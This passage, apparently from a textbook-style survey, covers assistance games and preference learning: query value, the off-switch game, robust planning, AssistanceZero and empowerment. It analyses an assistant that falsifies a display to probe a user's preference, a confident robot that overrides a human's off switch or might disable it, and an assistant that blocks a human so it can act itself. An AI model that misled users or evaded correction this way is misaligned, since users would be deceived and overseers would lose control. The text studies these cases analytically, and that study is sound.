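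Today both nodes happen to be CPU nodes, one from each maker. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite maker and earns 1. Her choice carries 0 bits about GPUs, so the assistant has to guess later and earns 5 on average. But it can alter the display so that one node appears to be a GPU node. She then chooses by the preference that matters, and the assistant learns it. She gets her favourite CPU only half the time, but the later job always goes to the right kind of node. With even odds on each preference, the possibilities compare like this:

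| What happens | First choice | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display, she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Altered display, she picks what looks best | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Honest display, she signals through her choice | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Honest display, she can send a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The altered display is the assistant's best response to a woman who takes the option with the highest immediate reward whenever her choice has no effect on the state of the world. Emmons and colleagues call this acting naively. She would never give up half a point to tell the assistant something. If the later job were worth v points instead of 10, misleading her would gain v/2 points and lose 0.5, so it would increase the total reward whenever v exceeded 1.

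The assistant has no reason to interfere if she plays her part of an optimal pair. She could pick the first node if she likes GPUs and the second if she likes CPUs, even though both are CPU nodes. This earns the same reward as the altered display. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere to reach the best joint reward. But the result depends on a code that nobody would guess, in which picking an Intel machine might mean "I like GPUs".

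Messages are a better solution. If she can say which kind of node she prefers, she can also take her favourite CPU, and the total rises to 11. The general theorem requires messages in both directions. A channel from the assistant to her isn't enough, because the missing information is hers. Emmons and colleagues don't think messages will remove the problem in practice. Communication takes time and effort, people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other, and an assistant that makes many decisions can't ask about all of them.

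They chose the word "interference" over "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world by allowing for the chance that the display is false. The probe can still work when she knows this. If half the displays that offer a GPU node are genuine, a woman who likes GPUs should expect 0.75 from the node labelled GPU and 0.25 from the other, so she still picks the first and reveals her preference.

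This defence fails for someone who takes the display at face value, as most users of software would. She is wrongly certain that she has a GPU node. "Interference" is the correct mathematical description, but it wouldn't reassure her. The assistant's probe misleads her even though the assistant shares her reward, so a shared reward doesn't guarantee honesty. If her dislike of being misled exceeds 4.5, the difference between 10.5 and 6, the honest display is better. But that dislike is one of her preferences, and the assistant would need to know about it before altering anything.

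An assistant can have two other reasons to interfere. One is to pass on information that only it has. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. It can hide the incompatible versions so that she picks one that works. Each act of hiding removes information, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy, some optimal pair of policies always avoids it. The altered GPU display still counts as interference by this standard, because it leaves a naive chooser with less information.

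The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a woman has to pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal odds. With a full manual, she would know exactly how much is at stake. With a summary, she would know only which setting is better and would expect it to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because with the manual she chooses wrongly more often when the stakes are low. Kleine Büning and colleagues argue that a robot that can change the world may, for the same reason, do better to make an option worthless. If the same woman chooses between a route worth 3 and one worth 1, she averages 2.76. If the robot makes the second route worth 0, she averages 2.86. These gains are small and depend on the Boltzmann model.

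Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each with one quality that the human sees and one that the assistant may see. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products from the human only lowered the reward. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was worth hiding, until hiding more would have removed too much of the human's information. The researchers suggest that future systems tell users when interference occurs and let them override it.

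### What probing costs

Even an open probe can lower the reward. Suppose a person values three rooms at 5, 2 and 1. She goes to the best one every day, so the robot never learns which of the other two she prefers. Locking her favourite room for a day would reveal this, but she would lose 3. If the robot later has to choose a room for her while the favourite is closed for repairs, knowing her preference will gain her 0.5 a day compared with tossing a coin, so it will take six such days to make up the loss.

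The partner may also resent being probed. Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether drivers accept it, and they warn that people might not always react well. Probing can also be dangerous on a real road, where a distracted driver may fail to react to a car that brakes as a test.

A person who notices the probing may start to behave differently, and the pair can then earn less than they would have without the probe. If the woman at the cluster discovered that the display was unreliable and began to choose at random, the pair would earn 5.5, less than the 6 they would have earned with an assistant that always told her the truth.

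Sadigh and colleagues mention that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when the car probes, but their model assumes that driving style stays the same, so this reaction could mislead the car further. Suppose a car starts with even odds that a driver is defensive or aggressive, and assumes that defensive drivers make room 90 percent of the time and aggressive ones 10 percent. After one refusal to make room, it becomes 90 percent sure that the driver is aggressive. If probing annoys defensive drivers so much that only 60 percent of them make room, it should be only 69 percent sure. After a second refusal, the car is 99 percent sure when it should be 84 percent sure, because it keeps treating annoyance that it caused as evidence of an aggressive driving style.

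## Asking the partner, and when a question is worth its cost

Many of the problems with probing arise because the robot tests people without telling them. The robot can often avoid them by asking a question instead. In an assistance game, the human earns more if the robot understands her, so she has no reason to mislead it. But answering takes time and attention, and she may misunderstand the question or answer carelessly, so the robot has to decide which questions are worth asking.

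### What an answer is worth

*Value of Information* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that talk with their users, gives the usual definition from decision theory. The value of a question is the reward the robot expects if it acts after hearing the answer, minus the reward it expects if it acts now, minus the cost of asking. The robot doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers. It keeps asking the question with the highest value until no question has a value above zero, and then it acts.

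Suppose a robot has to hand someone a hammer or a wrench. The right tool earns a reward of 10 and the wrong one earns 0, and the robot believes with probability 0.6 that the person wants the hammer. If it acts now, it hands over the hammer, and its expected reward is 6. A perfectly reliable answer would guarantee 10, so the answer is worth 4 before subtracting the cost of asking.

If the answer is right only 80 percent of the time, perhaps because the workshop is noisy, there are two cases to consider:

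- The robot hears "hammer" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Its belief in the hammer rises to 0.48/0.56 = 0.86, and it hands her the hammer.
- The robot hears "wrench" with probability 0.44. Its belief in the wrench rises to 0.32/0.44 = 0.73, and it hands her the wrench.

It is right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, so it expects 8, and the answer is worth 2.

Now suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.95 that she wants the hammer. If it acts without asking, it earns 9.5 on average. If it asks and hears "wrench", its belief falls only to 0.83, so it still hands her the hammer. The answer can't change what the robot does, so it is worth nothing, even if there is no penalty for asking. In this problem, let b be the robot's belief, before asking, in the tool it thinks she more likely wants. An answer that is right with probability q is worth 10(q − b) if q is greater than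 b, and nothing otherwise.

That worthless answer still gives 0.06 bits of information about which tool she wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares an assistant that asks only if the answer is worth more than its cost with a variant that weighs the amount of information in the answer against the cost. In the workshop, if asking cost very little, the variant would ask and then hand over the hammer whatever she answered.

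Judging one question at a time can also undervalue asking. If the person said "wrench" three times and her errors were independent, the robot's belief in the hammer would fall from 0.95 to 0.23, and it would change its choice. A plan to ask three times is worth 0.18 before any deduction for asking, even though the first question is worth nothing on its own. In practice her errors may not be independent, since someone who misunderstood the question once will probably misunderstand it again.

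An answer can also matter without changing the robot's belief. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats permission separately from information. A robot may be sure that its partner wants the old newspapers gone and still need permission to throw them out.

How much is lost by asking a question depends on what else the person could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that need the same person's attention. A question about one task takes attention that the others may need, while searching for the answer takes only the agent's own time. After asking, the agent can do other work until the person replies.

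### Learning and acting in one process

In a longer task, the robot has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares two designs. In *reward learning*, one module estimates what the human wants and a second module acts on that estimate. In *assistance*, a single process does both, and asking is one of the actions it can plan. Shah explained the paper's argument on the podcast TalkRL.

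In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't talk to it. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistance robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her which filling she wants, and then add it. A reward-learning robot can't form this plan, because the module that acts can't ask questions.

To put numbers on the difference, let Alice come home in an hour, and let the crust take an hour and the rest half an hour:

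| Robot | Pie ready after | Chance of the right pie |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the filling and starts baking | 1.5 hours | 1 in 3 |
| Waits to learn the filling, then starts baking | 2.5 hours | Certain |
| Makes the crust, then asks | 1.5 hours | Certain |

The assistance robot can also tell which questions are relevant. In Shah's example, a new household robot that uses reward learning asks its owner when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer would give it information about her reward function. The robot has to predict what it will be doing to see that the last two questions can wait, and only the module that acts can make that prediction. Suppose knowing the colour would add 10 to the reward if the robot paints the house, and the chance of painting this month is 1 in 1,000. The answer is then worth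 0.01 this month. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot should wait to ask until someone plans to paint.

A third advantage is that the assistance robot can learn from what people do while it helps them. For example, it puts the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, and fetches the mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot would have to watch her finish the task before it could help the next time.

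These advantages all come from mixing learning with action. Shah and colleagues show that the two designs are equivalent if all the communication happens before any of the action. Some people have suggested alternating between the modules, with perhaps ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. Shah rejects this because the modules still don't share their plans. A designer could recover part of the benefit by limiting a kitchen robot to questions about cooking, but would then have to predict what will be relevant.

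Shah's argument is about optimal robots and doesn't explain how to build one. An optimal assistant needs a lot of computation, because it must keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and consider how each possible answer would change its later plans. With five possible questions and three possible answers to each, there are 15 question-answer pairs at every step and about 577 billion sequences over ten steps, before counting any other actions. Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games are hard to scale up partly because of this difficulty and partly because they need accurate models of people. Reward learning avoids much of the planning, so it remains a sensible choice when someone can answer all the questions before the work begins.

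### Asking for another demonstration

A robot that has already watched a person can use her demonstrations to decide what to ask. The robot of Merker and colleagues, introduced earlier, names the features that vary suspiciously widely and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then learns from both sets, assuming a high β for the named features only in the new set and for the other features only in the old set.

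The robot compares every possible set of neglected features to find which ones the person neglected. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so eight features give 256 sets. A language model first shortens the list of features by removing those that most people wouldn't care about, such as the distance to an apple.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm carrying a cup, with four features that mattered: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated human gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. Targeted requests led to better rewards than requests about random features, whichever one or two features had been neglected, though the size of the advantage varied. When the neglected feature was height, the robot did well from the start because paths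 that were good on the other three features also happened to be good on height. The advantage generally remained when the researchers added four irrelevant objects. However, the simulated human always attended to exactly the features the robot named, and real people may not.

Twelve people then guided a real Franka robot arm through a similar task. Each of them gave new demonstrations under three conditions:

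- In the *unguided* condition, the robot simply asked for more demonstrations.
- In the *rollout* condition, it first carried out the task as it had learned it, so that people could see what was wrong.
- In the *explanation* condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

The researchers told everyone all four goals beforehand, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the effect of the request, not the robot's ability to find the gap. True reward rose by 0.021 after explanations, and fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and 0.016 after rollouts, on a scale where 1 is the whole range among the test paths. Explanations differed significantly from each of the other conditions. After watching a rollout, people often misidentified the feature that needed work.

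Much of this small gain depended on the different values of β the robot assumed for the old and new demonstrations. When the researchers gave every feature equal weight, the reward after explanations fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So explanations seem to help largely by showing the robot what the person was attending to.

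The explanations didn't make the work noticeably easier. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire were 25.6 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after rollouts, and the differences weren't significant. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred rollouts said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

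### Asking which of two paths is better

A person who found it hard to demonstrate everything at once may find it just as hard the second time. In their October 2026 follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot show her two paths and ask which she prefers. The robot first corrects its belief, so that it is very uncertain about neglected features and nearly sure that irrelevant ones have no weight. It then chooses the pair for which her answer should give it the most information about her reward. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the robot is less likely to ask about things that don't matter than if it used this rule without correcting its belief.

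The researchers compared this method with the standard one in simulations of an arm carrying a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil. The largest improvement, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in one version of the utensil task. Averaged over all 20 versions, the method did 13.0 percent better after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten. Mistakes in identifying the neglected features lowered the starting performance because the robot discarded what it had correctly learned about other features.

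Twelve people then answered ten questions about simulated paths for each of two tasks, with and without the corrected belief, and with and without an explanation naming the neglected feature. The corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers again supplied the correct list of neglected features, so errors in finding them could not affect the results.

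This time the explanations also significantly reduced people's workload and made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. They didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and people didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions.

Choosing between two paths is clearly less physical work than moving an arm. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for demonstrations in the earlier study. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but that difference wasn't significant, and without the physical part it shrank from 6.8 points to 2.6. The two studies also used different groups of people.

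### When the question shapes the answer

Naming a feature draws a person's attention to it and away from the rest. In the Franka study, people's demonstrations varied more on the features the robot hadn't named. For example, they seem to have become less careful about keeping the cup upright because the robot had asked about the laptop. A robot that treated the new demonstrations as equally informative about every feature could wrongly conclude that people didn't mind spills.

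Preference questions can have a similar effect. If path A keeps the cup 20 centimetres farther from a person than path B but tilts it slightly, someone told to focus on distance will choose A. The robot then learns that she values distance, but not how much tilting she would accept to get it. One participant in the follow-up study wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors".

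In the follow-up's simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped during the first few questions, but performance then declined as the robot asked more. Each answer made the robot give more weight to the named feature without showing how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the explanation as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this with people.

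What a robot learns also depends on which options it offers. If it only offers safe paths, people have no chance to reject dangerous ones. Merker and colleagues cite work showing that a reward learned from such choices rates unacceptable behaviour too highly. They therefore included arbitrary paths, which they showed in simulation because it would be unsafe for a real arm to follow them.

### Proposals people cannot judge

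A robot can also ask by proposing something and seeing whether the person accepts it. Her answer is a guide to her preferences only if she can tell whether the proposal is good. A programmer may reject a large rewrite that would improve her code because checking it would take all day.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by giving the probability that she accepts as

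P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). ΔV is how much better the proposal is for her than the current state, d is how far it departs from that state, and g turns that distance into a burden of evaluation. ρ measures how much the burden puts her off, and κ how decisively she responds.

Suppose κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², and the assistant proposes a rewrite at distance 3. It initially thinks the rewrite is equally likely to gain her 3 or lose her 3. She rejects it. If the assistant ignores the burden, it expects her to reject a good rewrite 5 percent of the time and a bad one 95 percent of the time, so it becomes 95 percent sure that she dislikes this one. But the burden is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so she would reject even a good rewrite 82 percent of the time. The assistant should therefore be only 55 percent sure that she dislikes it.

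The assistant therefore needs to learn how large a change she can judge. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is one she is more likely to reject than accept, as long as the burden grows faster than the benefit. Whatever her ρ is, she can judge very small changes and will reject enormous ones, so neither reveals much about it. In their example, where the benefit equals the distance and the other values are as above, she is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2. Her answer is most informative about ρ at a distance of about 3, where she accepts 18 percent of the time. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will not make these more informative proposals.

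One experiment compared planners on simulated users who were moving towards one of four hidden goals and could receive five proposals. When proposals were hard to evaluate, an assistant that planned two steps ahead reached the right goal in 51.5 percent of runs, compared with 21.5 percent for one that had the same model of the user but considered only the next step. When proposals were easy to evaluate, planning ahead did not improve results.

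A second task separated the benefit of learning from the benefit of looking ahead. An assistant that anticipated how an answer would change its belief succeeded 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for one that looked equally far ahead but planned with its current belief. The simulated users followed the same response formula that the planner assumed, so these results don't show how well the formula describes people.

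### Questions over many days

A household robot can ask a few questions at first and remember the answers. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots that helped one person for five days, or three people in turn for nine days. Once an hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., the robot saw what the person was doing and either helped immediately or first asked what she intended to do or what specific help she needed.

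One version learned when to ask from these rewards, where c is the cost of a question:

| Robot's choice | Acting without asking would be right | Acting without asking would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | −1 |
| Asks | −c | 1 − c |

If p is the probability that acting without asking would be wrong, and c is the penalty for asking, then acting is worth 1 − 2p and asking is worth p − c. Judged by these rewards alone, the robot should ask when p is greater than (1 + c)/3. With a penalty of 0.2, the threshold is a 40 percent chance of a mistake. Even with no penalty, it is 33 percent, because an unnecessary question forgoes the reward for helping without asking.

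Robots generally inferred the person's needs better when they could ask questions, especially in the more open-ended tasks, but asking more often didn't always help. To compare the methods, He and colleagues divided accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. By this measure, a robot that asks a question at every other step must be right 90 percent of the time to match one that never asks and is right 60 percent of the time.

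Some methods that relied on prompting a language model asked too many questions, while others asked too few and acted on poor guesses. The version that learned from the rewards above, and another trained to weigh the burden of asking against the harm from errors, had a better balance. They often asked many questions early and fewer as they gained experience, though that experience was less reliable when the person or the home changed from day to day.

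The study couldn't measure fatigue, because the simulated people always answered truthfully and each question cost the same. A real person may answer less carefully as the questions pile up. In the workshop example, if the robot's belief in the hammer is 0.6 and the partner's accuracy falls from 80 to 65 percent, the value of an answer would fall from 2 to 0.5, and at 60 percent accuracy it would be zero. Each question would probably also bother her more, so a robot that relied on her accuracy and patience from the first day would keep asking for too long.

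## Acting well while the preference stays uncertain

A robot eventually has to act, even if it has run out of useful questions and several preferences are still possible. According to an earlier theorem, a robot with nothing more to learn should act on the mean of its belief. That works if the belief is sound and the robot has to choose alone, but often the human is still there and can stop a bad plan.

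### Leaving the decision to the human

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot with a plan worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes U as a random draw by Nature, which makes this a one-round assistance game with U as the hidden reward parameter.

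Suppose the robot believes that the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. If the human always decides correctly, its options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she stops the plan in exactly the cases where it would do harm. In general, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

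Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is what the robot would give up by switching off, here 6, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting, here 8. Neither term can be negative, so if she always decides correctly, the robot loses nothing by letting her decide and never has a reason to disable the switch.

This argument holds only if her decision depends on U. If a faulty switch stopped 40 percent of plans at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

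People also make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad:

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 5.3 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

When its belief is above about 0.974, the robot expects her to block more good plans than bad ones, so it acts without her. This is the right choice if its belief is accurate. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

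But the robot makes the same calculation when its belief is wrong. It can reach 99 percent confidence by counting one habit as several pieces of evidence, or because the true preference is missing from its list. If such plans are good only 60 percent of the time, the robot overrides her expecting to gain 0.3 but loses 7.3 on average. The off switch is then least effective when she needs it most, because the error behind the bad plan also makes the robot ignore her. A robot that is completely certain of U will wait only if it thinks she never makes mistakes, because it would treat any objection as a mistake.

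For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the paper derives

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the robot's mean estimate is 1. If σ is 3, waiting gains 0.60, and if σ is 1, it loses 0.13. So two robots with the same mean estimate can differ in whether they wait for her decision, because one is more confident.

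Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of U, and found that the robot and human earned the most reward when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but in the simulation this excess uncertainty led the robot to make too little use of what it knew. The loss was greater when the robot had more plans to choose from.

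The game also leaves out other sources of information. A robot that could learn about U elsewhere might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

### Choosing for the worst case

The calculations so far need probabilities. Sometimes the designer has no trustworthy prior and knows only the feasible set, the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli propose that the robot then choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss:

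x* = argmin over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x)

When a robot plans on someone's behalf, L(r, x) is how much less reward, measured by r, that person would get from x than from the best policy for r.

The person in the earlier example always pressed the left button, either because she likes pressing it or because it led to room X. Someone has now swapped the doors, and the robot must choose for her. The option she wants is worth 1 to her, and a café is worth 0.6 either way.

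| Robot's choice | Loss if she likes pressing left | Loss if she likes X | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Press right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the café | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robust robot takes her to the café. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods instead pick a feasible reward and act as if it were true, which risks a loss of 1 in this example.

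Caution can reduce expected reward. Suppose most people who behave like this want X, so the robot could reasonably be 95 percent sure that she does. Pressing right would then be worth 0.95 on average, which is 0.35 more per visit than the café. The worst-case rule can't use the 95 percent, because it gives every feasible reward the same influence, however implausible. Adding an implausible candidate to the feasible set can never reduce the worst-case loss and may increase it a lot. This matters most in new environments, where the feasible set often allows almost any reward for events the robot has never observed.

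Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. In the example it is 0.4. If the designer will accept a loss of at most 0.1, no choice is safe enough, so the robot needs more evidence or the designer must accept a weaker guarantee. Seeing an optimal person press one button after the swap would reduce the uninformativeness to 0. Letting her choose for herself would do the same, if she is there and knows about the swap.

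It can also be 0 without any new evidence if the robot only has to match the person's own results in the original environment. The robot can copy her policy and earn exactly what she earned, whichever feasible reward is true. Improving on her results is harder to guarantee.

Finding the worst case can take a lot of computation. The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. If the feasible rewards allow the first policy to be anywhere from 2 worse to 6 better, the robust estimate is the midpoint, 2 better, with an error of up to 4. The designer still can't tell which policy is better, but knows how large the error could be.

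### Planning a house without seeing the blueprint

The examples so far involve a single decision. In the Minecraft game described earlier, a house takes up to 1,500 steps, and the assistant never sees the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. If the assistant thinks an empty spot should hold stone with probability 0.7, the expected reward for placing stone there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability is only 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant should leave the spot alone unless placing stone would help in some other way. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while adding decorations requires a lot.

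PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build houses from a known blueprint but barely helped when the blueprint was hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for it, because the reward depended partly on what the human did and even a sensible guess about a block was sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but then it no longer shared the human's reward. The researchers warn that such an assistant might stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

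Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. It works like this:

1. The network reads the history of states and actions. It proposes assistant actions, estimates the value of the position, and predicts the human's next action and the type of block that belongs in each location.
2. A search tries out sequences of moves. For each assistant action, it samples a human response from the network's predictions and works out what the world would look like.
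3. The search scores each move by its expected reward under the predicted blueprint, then continues from the new position.
4. Training adjusts the network to propose the actions that the search favoured and to predict the actual blueprint and human actions more accurately.

Predicting each location separately keeps the belief manageable. With 1,100 locations and ten block types, the network outputs 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities are enough to score the next block, because the reward for placing it depends only on what belongs in that location.

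Without its memory of earlier steps, the network contributed nothing, down from about 25 percent of the house. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game.

The assistant also needed a realistic human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared simulated builders with them:

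| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by PPO to maximize reward, with some noise | 12.2 | 99% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first builder approximates the Boltzmann-rational human of the earlier sections. It predicted people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with builders that only maximized reward did worst when paired with other builders. The combination of imitation and planning generally produced the best assistants, so the researchers used it for their final comparison.

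That comparison included two assistants trained more like current AI products. One learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict human actions and acted when it was confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other received further training to imitate a skilled human assistant.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
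| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying orders and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

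The imitation assistant was a fairly weak competitor because its examples of human assistance came from only nine sessions. The participants also had an unusually definite preference, because the game showed them a transparent blueprint to follow. Someone designing her own house might break a block because she had changed her mind, and the assistant would have to work out whether she wanted the rest removed too.

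### Helping without estimating the reward

AssistanceZero needs a model of the human and a large collection of possible goals to train on. Three other approaches let the robot help without estimating what she wants. They differ in what the robot sees while it learns, and this affects what they can guarantee:

| Approach | What the robot observes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing the human's influence | The world and her actions | Under strong assumptions, a minimum for her average reward over many possible goals |
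| Adaptive play | Her actions only | Convergence to the lowest cost, if the cost has a suitable shape and she keeps adapting |
| Repeated assistance games | Her action and the reward in each round | About 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round |

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) takes the first approach. Its robot tries to maximize the human's *empowerment*, measured as the information that her current action carries about future states. If she presses each of two buttons half the time, her press carries 1 bit when the buttons open different rooms and 0 bits when they open the same room. A robot that moves an obstacle out of her way usually increases her empowerment because her next step can lead to more places.

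To estimate this quantity, the method learns to predict future states with and without the human's action as an input. It rewards the robot when including her action improves the prediction, so the robot doesn't need to know which future she prefers.

The paper also relates empowerment to reward. If E is the human's empowerment and J is her average reward over a range of possible goals, then for a sufficiently long horizon

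√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Raising a person's empowerment raises a lower bound on the average reward. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. It does not guarantee a benefit for any one goal. A real person usually cares about a few outcomes, and increasing her influence over the others may not help her.

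The researchers tested the method with simulated cooks in the video game Overcooked:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but the reward-inference robot did no better than a random one in the ring-shaped kitchen and much worse in the cramped room. The new method therefore beat an inference method that failed at this task, and a better inference method might have won. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowering robot followed the cook's lead. It waited for her to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although finishing a second, nearly full pot might have been quicker.

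Empowerment can also conflict with what someone wants. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer holiday destinations to choose from. An assistant that only tried to keep their options open would oppose the decision. The version of the measure used here also depends, oddly, on how she actually behaves. If she always presses left, her press carries 0 bits whatever the buttons do, so the robot has no incentive to keep either room available.

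Adaptive play uses even less information. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, consider a human who tries to minimize a cost that depends on her action x and a helper's action u. The helper sees only x. One application is an exoskeleton, a wearable machine that supports a person's legs as she adapts her walk to save energy. The machine can observe her movements but can't measure her effort directly.

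In each round, the helper commits to a rule that ties its action to hers:

u = (last u) + ν · L · (x − last x)

L is a direction drawn from a fixed set, and ν sets how strongly the helper responds. The human adapts to this rule for a while, and the helper starts the next round from wherever she ends up.

For example, let the cost be (x − u)² + (u − 4)², which is lowest when both actions are 4. If the helper always plays 0, she can do no better than play 0 too, at a cost of 16. Now suppose the helper alternates between raising u by 0.5 for each unit she adds to x and lowering it by 0.5:

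| Round | Helper's response to an increase in x | x | u | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | Raises u | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Lowers u | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Raises u | 4 | 3.6 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Lowers u | 3.68 | 3.76 | 0.064 |

The helper never learns the formula. Each rule gives the person some control over u, and she uses it to lower her own cost. The previous pair of actions always satisfies the new rule, so a person who adapts fully cannot end up worse off than in the previous round. From the second round on, the cost in this example falls by a factor of five each round.

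Isa and colleagues prove this kind of steady convergence when the cost is smooth, the cost is steep wherever it is well above its minimum, and the helper's rules give the human directions in which she can improve. The steepness condition rules out places where she would get stuck short of the best outcome. If she adapts imperfectly, the pair approaches the minimum but may stay a small distance above it. A strong response by the helper amplifies her errors, while a weak one slows learning.

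The experiments involved balancing a simulated pole on a cart and a study with people, in which the pairs consistently converged. Isa's poster (2026) reports 80 participants, ten for each starting point. The method suits adjustments that a person can make gradually and whose effort she can feel, such as how she walks. It couldn't help the kitchen robot, because a choice between soup and a sandwich has no small steps.

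### How repetition builds a code

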